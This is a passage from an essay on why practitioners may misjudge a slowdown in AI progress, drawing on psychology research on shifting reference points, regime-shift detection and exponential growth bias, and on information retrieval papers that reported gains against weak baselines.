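degrees warmer than normal. The current level has dropped out and only the rate is left. Suppose the climate warms by 0.05 degrees a year and the average lag is four years. Every year then feels 0.2 degrees too warm, in 2030 as in 2090. If the warming slowed by half, the feeling would shrink to 0.1 degrees as the fast years passed out of memory. An observer with a moving reference point is therefore blind to the level but responds to the pace.

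In practice the response may be too weak to notice. Moore and colleagues applied their reference point to 40 climate simulations of the 21st century with high emissions. Although the warming was severe, 26% of years were still cooler than people would have expected. A practitioner with such a reference point would sometimes find a year disappointing when nothing had slowed, and could easily mistake a real slowdown for another of those years. The researchers did not test this, because they studied how people reacted to temperatures, not to changes in the speed of warming. The window of two to eight years can also hardly apply to AI, since eight years ago was before GPT-2.

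The weather comparison still gives a reason to be wary of measuring progress by enthusiasm. If people comment less on equally unusual weather as it recurs, they may also comment less on equally large advances in AI. An observer who judged the pace of AI by how excited people sound online would then report a slowdown during steady progress.

Reference points can also move when one generation replaces another. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome" in a 1995 article, which Moore and colleagues cite. He argued that each generation of scientists in his field takes the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there, so nobody registers the whole decline. The article did not report an experiment. Moore and colleagues note that the shift they found is much faster than generational turnover.

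Ho and colleagues estimate that AI capability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Someone who joined the field in 2025 has known only the faster pace. If progress fell back to the earlier pace, that person would see a slowdown, while a colleague who started in 2020 might see a return to normal. Someone who joined after the slowdown would have no faster years to compare with. This suggests that the people most likely to notice a slowdown are those who joined during the fast period and are still in the field when it ends.

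### What counts as a breakthrough

The examples so far involve judging quantities such as temperature. Practitioners also sort results into categories, such as breakthroughs and routine improvements, and those categories can broaden.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue end of the range fell from half at first to 6% after 350 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose mix stayed the same didn't change their answers.

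The effect persisted in several variations of the experiment. It appeared among 39 students even though the researchers told those affected that blue dots would become rarer, and among 37 students whether the drop was gradual or abrupt. In another version, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to answer consistently and gave others the same request plus a chance of a $10 bonus. The effect shrank with the bonus but not with the request alone. It also held for more complex judgements. In a study with 48 students, those who were shown fewer threatening faces over time started to see neutral faces as a threat. When unethical proposals became rare in a set of 240 research proposals, participants acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

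Suppose a field produces 20 real breakthroughs a year, and the number then falls to 10. If people start calling 10 lesser results breakthroughs, they will still count 20, and anyone who relies on the count will miss the slowdown. This could happen without any intent to mislead. For example, a conference that must award a fixed number of prizes would give out just as many after the slowdown as before.

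The reverse also happened. In a version with 22 other students, the researchers raised the share of blue-end dots from 6% to 50% for some of them, and those students began to reject dots they had previously accepted. By analogy, people in a field that speeds up may come to call fewer things breakthroughs, so that great progress seems ordinary. This may help explain why users found so little to admire in new models during 2024 and 2025, when the measures show an acceleration, though nobody has tested that explanation.

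This result may not apply to noticing a slowdown, for two reasons. The students judged single dots and didn't have to say how common blue ones were. In the version with the warning, they knew that blue dots were becoming rarer and still widened what they called blue. A researcher could likewise call a modest paper a breakthrough and still say, if asked, that the field has slowed down.

The other reason is that the effect depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cite many studies, mostly of visual search, in which people do the opposite. When targets are rare, they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, and they miss more of the real ones. Someone who skims a hundred papers a week for the one that matters is doing something closer to searching, and might overlook some of the few real advances in a slow year, which would make the slowdown seem worse than it was.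 Someone who assesses each new model as it comes out is more like Levari's students.

### Less evidence for decline than for improvement

People also "demand less evidence to diagnose lasting decline than lasting improvement," according to researchers quoted by ArtsJournal, who report this result from many methods and settings. A review article, *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, describes the same asymmetry in judgements of tipping points, the moments when people decide that a series of small changes amounts to a lasting one.

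The same is true of character. The psychologists Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein found that people need more evidence to conclude that someone has become a better person than a worse one, according to Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*. In studies of this kind, participants typically see the evidence piece by piece and stop when they think they recognise a pattern.

In a slowdown, the pace of progress declines while the level keeps improving. The asymmetry predicts that people who attend to the pace will accept that it has dropped on rather little evidence, while people who attend to the level will want a lot of evidence that the latest models are better. Until they have it, the second group may think that progress has stalled. Both groups would therefore be prone to announce a slowdown too early and notice an acceleration too late. The false alarms of November 2024 and August 2025 fit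 this well.

The idea that people need less evidence to recognise bad news than good news fits American productivity less well. The Council of Economic Advisers took about six years to recognise the full slowdown of the 1970s and about five to recognise the acceleration of the 1990s. If economists had needed much less evidence for bad news, the first delay should have been clearly shorter. They may have been protected from this asymmetry by having a statistical series to follow and an institution that published an estimate every year. Or they may have been reluctant to give up an optimistic forecast, which would have delayed their recognition of the slowdown.

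People also overestimate how much evidence they will wait for before making a judgment. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* reports seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Some participants saw the evidence piece by piece and stopped when they had decided. Others saw a sample and predicted how many pieces they would need. The first group decided after fewer pieces than the second group predicted. A practitioner may therefore sincerely promise to wait for a year of data before calling a slowdown, but still call it after two weak releases.

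O'Brien (2022) offers a possible reason why people sometimes give no credit for real progress. He suggests that a fixed threshold leads them to ask whether someone did what they were supposed to do, rather than how much progress that person made. Improvement that falls short of the threshold may then look like no improvement. He was writing about how people judge one another, but users disappointed by GPT-5 may have judged it similarly.

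The threshold for noticing change may also depend on the observer's interests. In a theory published in Psychological Review, O'Brien (2024) proposes that what people perceive depends partly on what the change would require of them and whether responding would be worth the effort. Admitting a slowdown would require a great deal of a laboratory that has just spent billions on one method, but nothing of an outside critic. If the theory is right, the two could look at the same chart and honestly disagree about whether anything has changed. The laboratory wouldn't necessarily be slower to notice, since its people also have the most to lose by finding out late.

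### Satisfaction depends on speed

The clearest reason to expect a letdown comes from research on satisfaction. Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, start from earlier findings that people are happier with an outcome when its level is high and when it is above some reference level. They add the speed at which it is improving. In the simplest version,

satisfaction = *a* × *L* + *b* × *L′*

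where *L* is the level, *L′* its rate of change, and *a* and *b* are the weights that a person gives to each. A student whose marks have risen quickly to 80 should be more satisfied than one whose marks have crept up to 80.

If the pace halves from 14 points a year to 7, the first term keeps growing, but more slowly, and the second falls at once by 7 × *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, satisfaction drops by 7, and the rising level takes a year to make up for it. If *b* is 3, it takes three years, and if *b* is near zero, the person hardly notices. So the theory allows both a sharp letdown and an unnoticed slowdown, depending on the weights.

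*The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study, found that the speed of change mattered more to people's satisfaction when the question described the outcome as a change rather than a level, when people valued the outcome for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, and when they controlled the outcome. AI companies usually present a model by how much it improves on the last one, which should make everyone more sensitive to speed. Researchers who build the models have some control over the outcome and often care about it for its own sake, while a lawyer who uses a model to draft contracts cares mainly about whether the drafts are good. If these results carry over, a slowdown should disappoint the researchers before it disappoints the lawyer.

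*The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect While Pursuing Multiple Sequential Goals* reports that past research has found rapid progress towards a goal pleasant and slow progress unpleasant, mainly when people weren't sure they would reach the goal. That uncertainty certainly exists in AI research. But the people in these studies were pursuing their own goals, and a practitioner judging a whole field may have had a good year personally while the field slowed down, or the reverse.

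An experiment on slowdowns would need to change the rate partway through. The closest is Watola's doctoral dissertation, *The Differential Effects of Position, Velocity, and Acceleration Feedback on Motivation* (2005). Watola gave people feedback on the level, speed or acceleration of their performance, and compared two patterns of performance over time. When performance accelerated, several signs of motivation increased over time. This fits the idea that people respond to a rising rate, but it doesn't prove it. Level and speed also rise when performance accelerates, so either could have raised motivation without anyone noticing the acceleration.

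Even if a slowdown does cause a letdown, noise in recent progress can cause one too. Suppose a practitioner compares today's best models with those of six months ago on an index that rises by 14 points a year, with errors of 2 points per reading. The expected gain is 7 points, but in about 11% of such comparisons, errors alone will make it look like 3.5 points or less. If the pace has halved, this happens in 50% of comparisons. A letdown of that size is therefore between four and five times as likely after a slowdown as without one, so someone who had given a slowdown a 10% chance should raise it to about 34%.

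Disappointment is therefore useful evidence of a slowdown, though on these numbers it is still more likely to be a false alarm than a true one. System neglect means reacting to the latest signal without enough regard for how noisy such signals are. A practitioner prone to it would treat disappointment as nearly conclusive.

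## How people revise beliefs when the pace may have changed

After a disappointing release, a practitioner has to judge whether the pace has changed or the release was a fluke. Companies get this wrong in both directions. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving resources into X-ray-based manufacturing and followed them, believing the technology was fundamentally shifting. The shift never came. A decade earlier, Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American bicycle market as a result. Massey and Wu (2005) mention both cases in *Detecting Regime Shifts* but warn against reading much into them. They ran three experiments in which every question had a known right answer.

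Their hypothesis, system neglect, was that people give too little weight to the system, meaning how precise the signals are and how often change occurs. If so, people should underreact most when signals are precise and changes are common, because such evidence deserves a large response. They should overreact most, or at least underreact least, when signals are noisy and changes are rare.

### Guessing when the urn has changed

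In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from an urn. Each sequence began with an urn that held mostly red balls. Before every draw, including the first, the computer might switch to an urn with mostly blue balls, and it never switched back. After each ball, participants typed the probability that the switch had happened. Everyone saw 18 sequences of ten balls and could win or lose up to 10 cents on each answer, depending on its accuracy.

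The urns had a 60 to 40, 75 to 25 or 90 to 10 mixture, so a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Combining the mixtures and switch probabilities gave 12 conditions. The screen showed both values throughout, so participants only had to work out whether the switch had happened.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer after each blue ball:

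new odds = *d* × (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the switch probability, and a draw from the blue urn is *d* times as likely to be blue as a draw from the red urn. The fraction allows for the chance that the computer has switched since the last ball, and multiplying by *d* accounts for the ball's colour. After a red ball, one divides by *d* instead.

With the 90-to-10 urns and a switch probability of 20%, the odds that a switch has happened start at zero and rise to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, before the first ball is drawn. If that ball is blue, the odds become 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. If the next ball is also blue, they become 9 × (2.25 + 0.2)/0.8, or about 27.6, a probability of 96%. In other conditions, the same two balls give a much lower probability.

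| Urns | Switch probability | After one blue ball | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 60 to 40 | 20% | 27% | 52% |
| 90 to 10 | 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 90 to 10 | 20% | 69% | 96% |

Someone who ignored the system completely might say 40% in every condition after one blue ball. They would be greatly overreacting in the top row and seriously underreacting in the bottom one.

### What people did with the evidence

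Massey and Wu measured each revision from the participant's own previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. People revised too little after blue balls in 11 of the 12 conditions. The shortfall was greatest with the 90-to-10 urns and a 20% switch probability, where the median revision was 0.116 and Bayes' rule required 0.231. With the 60-to-40 urns and a 2% switch probability, the median revision was 0.022 and Bayes' rule required 0.056.

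These four figures support system neglect less clearly than they seem to. The absolute shortfall was larger in the precise, unstable condition, but people there made half the revision they should have, compared with about 40% in the noisy, stable condition.

Massey and Wu got better evidence by fitting a model to all the answers to estimate the switch probability and the precision that people acted on. When the switch probability on the screen was 2%, people answered as if it were 3.4%, and when it was 20%, they answered as if it were 10%. When a blue ball should have multiplied the odds by 1.5, people multiplied them by about 2.1, and when it should have multiplied them by 9, they multiplied them by about 5.5. People took the system into account, but they treated very different systems as though they were similar.

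The second experiment, with 32 students, used different systems that led to the same right answer. With 60-to-40 urns and a 5% switch probability, drawing three red balls and then three blue ones implies a 41% chance that a switch has occurred. With 80-to-20 urns and a 15% switch probability, the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost exactly the same chance. Students tended to think a switch was likelier when the sequence looked like one, as in the first case, than when only the system suggested it. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between conditions matched the predictions of system neglect.

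In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. Overall, they overreacted, changing their predictions 42% more often than they would have if they had followed Bayes' rule. When they first bet on blue, the chance that the urn had switched was on average only 11% in the noisiest and most stable condition, compared with 90% in the most precise and unstable one.

The kind of answer people have to give can turn underreaction into overreaction. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give probabilities start from their previous answer and adjust it too little, while people who have to choose between red and blue can't make small adjustments. By analogy, a forecaster who updates the probability of a slowdown every month may adjust it too slowly, and a columnist who has to decide whether AI progress has stalled may change sides too often.

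### Practice, brain scans and a rival explanation

Participants in these experiments faced a new system in almost every sequence, which may have kept them from learning. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) therefore gave each of 240 people 20 sequences from a single system. After every sequence, the computer revealed whether and when the urn had switched. Earnings rose from 84% to 87% of what a perfect reasoner would have made, and system neglect shrank but didn't disappear.

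Most of the learning took place where the balls were precise signals. People learned least in conditions where a red ball often came straight after a new blue one and so seemed to rule out a switch. How often this happened accounted for 40% of the variation in learning across conditions. But there were only 12 conditions, and Li and colleagues did not vary the feedback separately from the system.

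Practitioners get worse feedback than these participants did. Nobody tells them at the end of the year whether the pace has changed, and the economists who studied American productivity needed years of data to find out. If people learn poorly when the balls they see seem to conflict, practitioners may not learn to recognise a slowdown even after a long career of following noisy releases.

More recently, Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner. They found the same pattern, with switch probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10% affecting people's answers as if they were about 4%, 5% and 7%. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas reflected how sensitive people were to the precision of the balls, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the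 front of the brain, reflected how sensitive they were to the switch probability. If these are separate processes, someone could be good at allowing for noise and still neglect how often change occurs.

A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that many other models would fit the behaviour. People might pull each stated probability towards the experiment's average of about 5%, ignore the numbers, or shade their answers towards 50%. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with such explanations. That is true of shading towards 50%, because it can't produce different answers when the right answers are all the same, as they were in the second experiment. But people could still have produced that result by pulling the switch probability itself towards the average.

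The learning study is better evidence against this explanation. Each participant saw only one system, so they couldn't average it with others in the experiment, and the pattern still appeared, though more weakly. However, participants may have brought their own idea of a typical system.

Someone who is told that the switch probability is 20% and acts as if it were 10% has made a mistake. A practitioner may deserve a less harsh judgment, because nobody tells them the probability, and a middling guess may be the most sensible response to not knowing it.

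### Which urn a fast-moving field resembles

A fast-moving field changes often, so it belongs with the high-switch-probability conditions, where system neglect predicts that people will underreact. But a single release is noisy evidence about the pace, more like a ball from the 60-to-40 urns, and people overreact to such evidence.

Using estimates from the first experiment, the model implies that with 60-to-40 urns and a 20% switch probability, people would react too slowly at first. After one blue ball, they would put the chance that a switch had occurred at 19%, when the correct answer is 27%. After four in a row they would be very slightly too sure, answering 84% when the correct answer is 83%. Their largest error would come after a red first ball, which is reassuring but still leaves a 14% chance of a switch, because the computer may have switched just before the draw. The model implies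 that they would answer about 5%. A practitioner who reasoned this way would be too reassured by one good release.

So whether the urn experiments predict that practitioners will miss a slowdown depends partly on how often they look. Suppose a field's pace has a 20% chance of changing in any year (an invented figure). The chance in any month is then less than 2%, and a month's news is noisy. Someone who judges the field monthly faces something like the top row of the table, and someone who reviews a whole year of data faces something closer to the bottom row. System neglect would make the monthly observer more prone to false alarms than the annual one, and less prone to misses. The false alarms of November 2024 and August 2025 fit this, but the tendency to need less evidence for decline could also explain them.

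Massey and Wu stress that their prediction is relative. They predict where people will underreact more, which is compatible with underreaction everywhere or overreaction everywhere. Their participants also knew what a switch would look like and that it could happen only once. A practitioner has to guess how often the pace changes and how much evidence a weak release provides, and the pace can change again before anyone knows whether it changed the first time.

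Participants had no stake in either urn. Massey and Wu expect people with a stake in the existing order to react more slowly, as a high-street retailer might to online shopping. They add that changing course is expensive, so some delay may make economic sense. Researchers could suspect that their method is yielding less and still reasonably wait before abandoning it.

### Expecting too little of exponential growth

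To judge whether growth has slowed, a practitioner needs an idea of what growth would look like without a slowdown. People usually underestimate exponential growth, an error called exponential growth bias.

William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people underestimate exponential growth by asking them to continue a growing series of numbers. One such series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in one experiment gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

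People correctly multiplied by a constant factor rather than extrapolating in a straight line, but the factor they chose was far too small. For a series that grew 2.7-fold at each step, they typically used a factor of about 1.2 or less.

Seeing more data can lead people to expect less growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 Dutch psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Those who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they think people rely on the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is divided into more steps. The students had only 20 seconds for each problem, so the effect may not carry over to people following AI. If it does, those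 who follow every release may expect less growth than those who look once a year.

The bias also affects how people see the recent past. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. On average, their guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

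Expertise somewhat reduces people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Econlib (2009) describes a study of compound economic growth in which about 90% of participants guessed too low, but experts underestimated less. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that people strongly overestimate their accuracy at such tasks, so practitioners may have the bias even if they feel immune to it.

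### When exponential growth becomes linear

Suppose a time horizon doubles every period until it reaches 8 hours, then grows by only 4 hours each period. The table shows how many hours the horizon is above or below what three observers expected. The first expects it to double again, the second expects the last gain to repeat, and the third expects it to grow by 20%, as people with a strong exponential growth bias might. Each period, all three base their forecasts on the latest actual level.

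| Period | Horizon in hours | Expects doubling | Expects the last gain again | Expects 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | +2 | +3.2 |
| 4 | 12 | −4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 5 | 16 | −8 | 0 | +1.6 |
| 6 | 20 | −12 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 7 | 24 | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | −20 | 0 | −0.8 |

The doubling has stopped by period 4, and the observer who expected doubling is disappointed at once. The observer who expects each gain to equal the last stops being surprised, because growth now matches that expectation. The observer with the strongest bias is still pleasantly surprised in period 6 and isn't disappointed until period 8. If each period lasts four months, that is 16 months later than the observer who expected doubling.

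Exponential growth bias would therefore make people more likely to miss a slowdown, unlike the asymmetry that makes them quick to diagnose decline. This is an inference from studies of extrapolation, because none of these experiments asked people to notice when exponential growth had become linear. It also applies only to people who think in hours, because anyone using a logarithmic chart would see the change as a bend.

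*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale reduced the error. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also found smaller errors on logarithmic scales, and errors were largest on ordinary scales late in the growth. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, partly because they misread the small marks on the axis. Someone who expects too much growth will find steady progress disappointing and may announce a slowdown that hasn't happened.

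Even people who know that growth has slowed may not grasp how much it matters. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* described a country with 974 cases of a disease. After 30 days, there would be about a million cases if they grew by 26% a day, but about 13,000 if they grew by 9%. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, highly educated participants vastly underestimated the effect of such a reduction, even though they knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. They did better when the question gave doubling times, which in this example are three and eight days.

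METR already publishes doubling times, which should help its readers. If the doubling time of the time horizon went from four months to eight, the horizon would grow 8-fold over two years instead of 64-fold. A practitioner could read the new doubling time correctly, agree that the field had slowed, and still plan for capability several times too high.

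## Research fields that reported gains while standing still

Even someone who reasons perfectly about evidence can miss a plateau if every new paper reports an improvement. For a decade, information retrieval researchers reported better search methods while the best scores on their standard tests barely moved. Hardly anyone noticed for years, though anyone could have by comparing the papers.

### A decade of search papers

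The task is ad hoc retrieval, in which a system ranks the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations, supplies collections in which human assessors have marked the relevant documents.

The usual measure is average precision. For each relevant document, one calculates the share of results up to and including that document that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The system's score is the average over all queries.

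*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC collections between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, yet there was little evidence that ad hoc retrieval had improved. A shorter workshop version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), counted 108 papers, 90 of them mainly about the quality of the results. Many new results from 2008 were below the median of a decade earlier. Terrier, a search program publicly available from 2005, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection, and only four results published after its release beat that score.

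The old systems had even been at a disadvantage, because the teams in the original evaluations worked without hindsight, while later researchers could study the collection and its answers for years.

Results did keep improving on another task in the same survey, topic distillation, which means finding the key web pages on a broad subject. The survey could therefore detect progress where it occurred.

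The researchers' choice of tests helped hide the lack of progress. They split and combined 11 original collections into 83 different ones for their 108 papers, and scores on different collections aren't comparable. Armstrong and colleagues found it troubling that the stagnation seemed to have "gone largely unremarked".

### How every paper can win

In this invented example, the best system on a collection scored 0.33 in the original evaluation. Four later papers each propose a new method and compare it with a baseline, the existing system the method is meant to improve on.

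| Paper | Baseline | New method | Reported gain | Compared with the old best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.27 | +12.5% | −0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.28 | +12% | −0.05 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.26 | +18% | −0.07 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.28 | +12% | −0.05 |

All four claims are true. A reader who compounded the gains would think search had improved by 67%, enough to raise a system's score from 0.24 to 0.40, but nobody has matched the earlier score of 0.33. Significance tests don't prevent this mistake, because they show only whether a method beats the chosen baseline by more than chance would explain.

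Combining the four methods might still produce a record result, but only if their gains add up. Suppose 30 of 100 queries fail because the searcher and the documents use different words. Two methods each fix 20 of these queries, but 18 of the queries they fix are the same. Together they fix 22, so adding the second method to a system that already has the first fixes only two more.

Researchers also benefit from choosing weak baselines. Most search methods have settings that researchers must tune to the collection, and time spent tuning the baseline reduces the gain they can report for their own method. In December 2018 the computer scientist Jimmy Lin gave an example in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*. The baseline in one recent paper was BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with extra weight for rare ones.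 BM25 scored 0.238 in the paper and 0.253 when Lin tuned it, a 6% gain without any new idea. Lin suspected confirmation bias rather than misconduct.

### Was there anything left to gain?

One reply was that retrieval had stopped improving because it was already about as good as it could get. In *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), Trotman and Keeler compared BM25 with people. For some queries, a second assessor had also judged which documents were relevant. They treated that assessor's choices as search results, shuffled them 10,000 times, and scored them against the first assessor's judgments. BM25 often scored within the human range, so they concluded there was little room for improvement.

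The argument has some force. If two people disagree about what is relevant, no ranking can satisfy both, and scores will level off well below 100%. But the evidence was thin. BM25 and the typical human result didn't differ significantly in three of seven comparisons, and one of those three used only five queries and another only four. Failing to find a difference with so few queries is weak evidence that there isn't one.

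In the same year, however, Cummins and colleagues searched for the ideal wording of each query and found wordings that nearly doubled a baseline system's average precision, according to *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016). A real search engine couldn't use this method because it requires knowing the answers, but the result shows that much higher scores were still possible on the test collections.

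Kharazmi and colleagues also questioned whether there had been a plateau. TREC describes what a searcher wants in three parts: a title of a few words, a sentence, and a paragraph. The record scores commonly came from systems that used all three, but many later papers used only the title, as a real search engine would have to. Kharazmi and colleagues replotted the results against the best title-only systems. On every collection they replotted, later papers had beaten the title-only record more than once, and on two collections most published results had beaten it.

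The 2009 survey therefore doesn't prove that ad hoc retrieval stood still, although researchers often cite it as proof. Progress was probably slow and uneven, and far smaller than the sum of the published gains.

The criticism of weak baselines held up better. Kharazmi and colleagues tested nine versions of search-result diversification, which reorders results to cover different aspects of a query, on 71 sets of results from TREC. Three versions used TREC's own lists of aspects, which a real system wouldn't have. They significantly improved 89% to 95% of the weakest sets, but at most three of the ten strongest. None of the other six versions significantly improved any of the strongest sets, and several made some of them significantly worse. An ideal reordering of the strong sets would still have scored much higher.

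None of seven published papers on diversification from 2010 to 2012 used a baseline that counted as strong in this study. Armstrong and colleagues had tested older techniques and found that gains added up on average, though not always. Kharazmi and colleagues suggest that early techniques may have been powerful enough to help almost any system, while later ones bring smaller gains and need stricter tests. If so, weak baselines become more misleading as a field slows down.

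### Neural networks fail the test, then pass it

By 2018 many retrieval researchers had turned to neural networks. Lin compared the results of two new papers with those of query expansion, an older method that adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. Properly tuned, the older method matched the best result of one paper (both scored 0.297) and clearly beat the other (0.299 against 0.272). Lin acknowledged that two examples couldn't establish how common the problem was, and the second paper had mainly concerned a different collection.

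For a systematic check, *Critically Examining the “Neural Hype”* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gathered 109 papers with results on Robust04, a 2004 TREC collection with 249 queries.

| System on Robust04 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Median title-only entry, 2004 | 0.258 |
| Tuned query expansion | 0.303 |
| The same, reordered by the best of five neural models | 0.315 |
| Best published neural result | 0.328 |
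| Best entry, 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best published result of any kind, from 2009 | 0.369 |

A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the median 2004 entry, and 60% reported best results below those of a free query-expansion program with its default settings. Only six beat the best 2004 entry. Some of the papers had other aims, such as speed, so a low score wasn't always a failure. But the comparison with the median seems fair, because those entries also used only the titles.

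Yang and colleagues also used five neural models to reorder the results of the tuned query expansion. One of them, DRMM, significantly improved the results, so the field had made some real progress alongside the illusory gains. The other four might have needed more training data than the collection provided.

Researchers could no longer claim not to know about the problem. By Lin's count, other works had cited the 2009 paper more than 130 times, and there had been workshops on the subject. Researchers kept using weak baselines because each of them still needed to report an improvement to get published. Even when researchers know about a plateau, the next reader won't see it if papers are still written the same way.

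Google had already introduced BERT by the time Yang and colleagues presented their study in July 2019. BERT is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before anyone trains it for a particular task. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reports results on MS MARCO, a test of finding passages that answer real web queries. The test scores a system by the position of the first correct passage, so a system that ranks it third gets one third of a point. On 2 January 2019 the best system scored 0.281. Five days later a system using BERT scored 0.359, 28% higher.

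At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks. The gains also carried over to Robust04, which had far less training data. *CEDR* (MacAvaney, Yates and colleagues, 2019) combined BERT with earlier neural ranking models and scored 0.538 on a measure of the top 20 results, compared with 0.503 for the best TREC entry. There was room for improvement, at least on that collection, contrary to what Trotman and Keeler had suggested.

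In December 2019, a year after his critique, Lin recanted his "heretical beliefs" about neural methods in *The neural hype, justified!*. Atsushi Keyaki, who summarised the piece for a Japanese computing magazine in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* (2022), reports that Lin now accepted that BERT and related models had brought large and real gains. Lin also thanked Google for releasing the code and the trained models.

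Lin was largely right about the past, because the papers he criticised had used weak baselines. But anyone who took his account of 2018 as a forecast would have been wrong within weeks. Good evidence that a field has plateaued is weaker evidence that the plateau will last, particularly when the next method may come from another field.

Researchers recognised the breakthrough within days but had taken about a decade to suspect the plateau. The jump was large, it appeared on a public leaderboard where every system took the same test, and the method was simple enough for others to repeat. No single result revealed the plateau, so someone had to collect a hundred papers to see it. The same difference could affect AI today, because developers can usually choose a weak rival in a paper proposing a new training technique, but not in a comparison of all leading models on common tests, like the ECI.

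### Pruning and metric learning

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its parameters. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common appeared in only 22 papers. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented methods from the 1980s and 1990s.

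Pruning worked, often shrinking networks with little or no loss of accuracy. But in the published results, later methods weren't consistently better than earlier ones, and the comparisons were too poor to show whether there had been any progress. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) still found the state of the field unclear three years later and reported that several papers had used badly chosen training settings.

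John Guttag, one of the reviewers, suggested that poor comparisons might have caused the stagnation as well as hidden it. The Society of Petroleum Engineers quotes him in a news summary as saying, "If you can't measure something, it's hard to make it better." Researchers who can't tell which method is best don't know which one to build on.

Metric learning trains a network to represent similar images by nearby points, for instance so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-tested the methods under equal conditions in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* and called the real improvements "marginal at best".

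Some of the apparent progress came from better networks. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, the first bird photograph that ResNet50 retrieved showed the right species 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet, so a method using ResNet50 could appear more than seven points better without adding anything.

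In most papers, researchers also used the test set to decide when to stop training. They measured test accuracy at intervals and reported the best reading. If 20 readings have independent random errors of one percentage point, the highest will be almost two points too high on average, even if the model never improved. Successive readings of the same model are not fully independent, so the real effect is smaller, but researchers also inflated their results by tuning settings on the test set. When settings were tuned on separate data, most of the methods performed about equally well.

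### When the next advance needs a different method

In these cases, poor comparisons made small or nonexistent gains look like progress. A field with excellent comparisons can also stall, because its method may be a local optimum.

Requiring every new method to beat the best existing one would have exposed the weak baselines in retrieval, but it could also trap a field at a local optimum. A new approach often starts out worse than one that people have been tuning for decades, as neural ranking did for much of the 2010s. Lin accepted the argument that existing models were local maxima as a good reason to explore neural methods, provided that researchers admit when a method falls short of the best known results and say what else it teaches.

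The history of BERT only partly supports this case for patience. BERT came from language processing, and the first system to use it for ranking was simple, so the breakthrough might have come just as soon without the earlier neural work on search. But *CEDR* improved on plain BERT by combining it with earlier neural ranking models, so some of that work was useful.

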